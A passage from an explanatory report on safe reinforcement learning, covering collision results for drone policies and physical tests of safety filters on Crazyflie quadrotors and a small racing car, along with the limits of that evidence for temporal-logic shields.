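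Policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when each robot observed only its surroundings. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1 in 600 episodes. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that, for robots that can set their velocity directly, the imitation error limits the probability of a collision at each step. The proof requires the artificial situations to cover those the robots will meet.

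### Tests on physical robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from small simulations with models that the experimenters wrote. The six tasks used by Carr and colleagues have between 37 and 5,976 states. The 2025 review describes the use of shields in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

The physical tests found for this report used safety filters for continuous motion. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a set path within fixed limits. At each step, their filter uses a model of the drone to check that a safe plan exists and changes the proposed command as little as possible. A controller trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was switched on. Such a controller can repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make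 the flight jerky.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers with the filter, penalized the agent when the filter corrected it, and started each episode only from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. These controllers flew more smoothly, followed the path better, needed less training data and broke no constraints during training. The researchers warn that an agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter.

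Gadipudi and colleagues tested their filter-free policies on up to five Crazyflie drones at once. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) used six, with a filter that stayed on during flight. The agents had learned in a simulator, in two sessions of 10 million steps that each took just over 11 hours, so the flights tested finished policies and did not show that a physical drone could learn safely from the start. Krasowski and colleagues mention a test of action projection on a physical F1TENTH car, a small-scale racing car.

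These tests show that a program can correct a learned policy's actions fast enough to control real machines. But the drone filters enforced limits on quantities such as position and distance, and none was a shield computed from a temporal-logic formula. The flights therefore did not test rules about the order of events, such as the three-second rule for the tank's valve.
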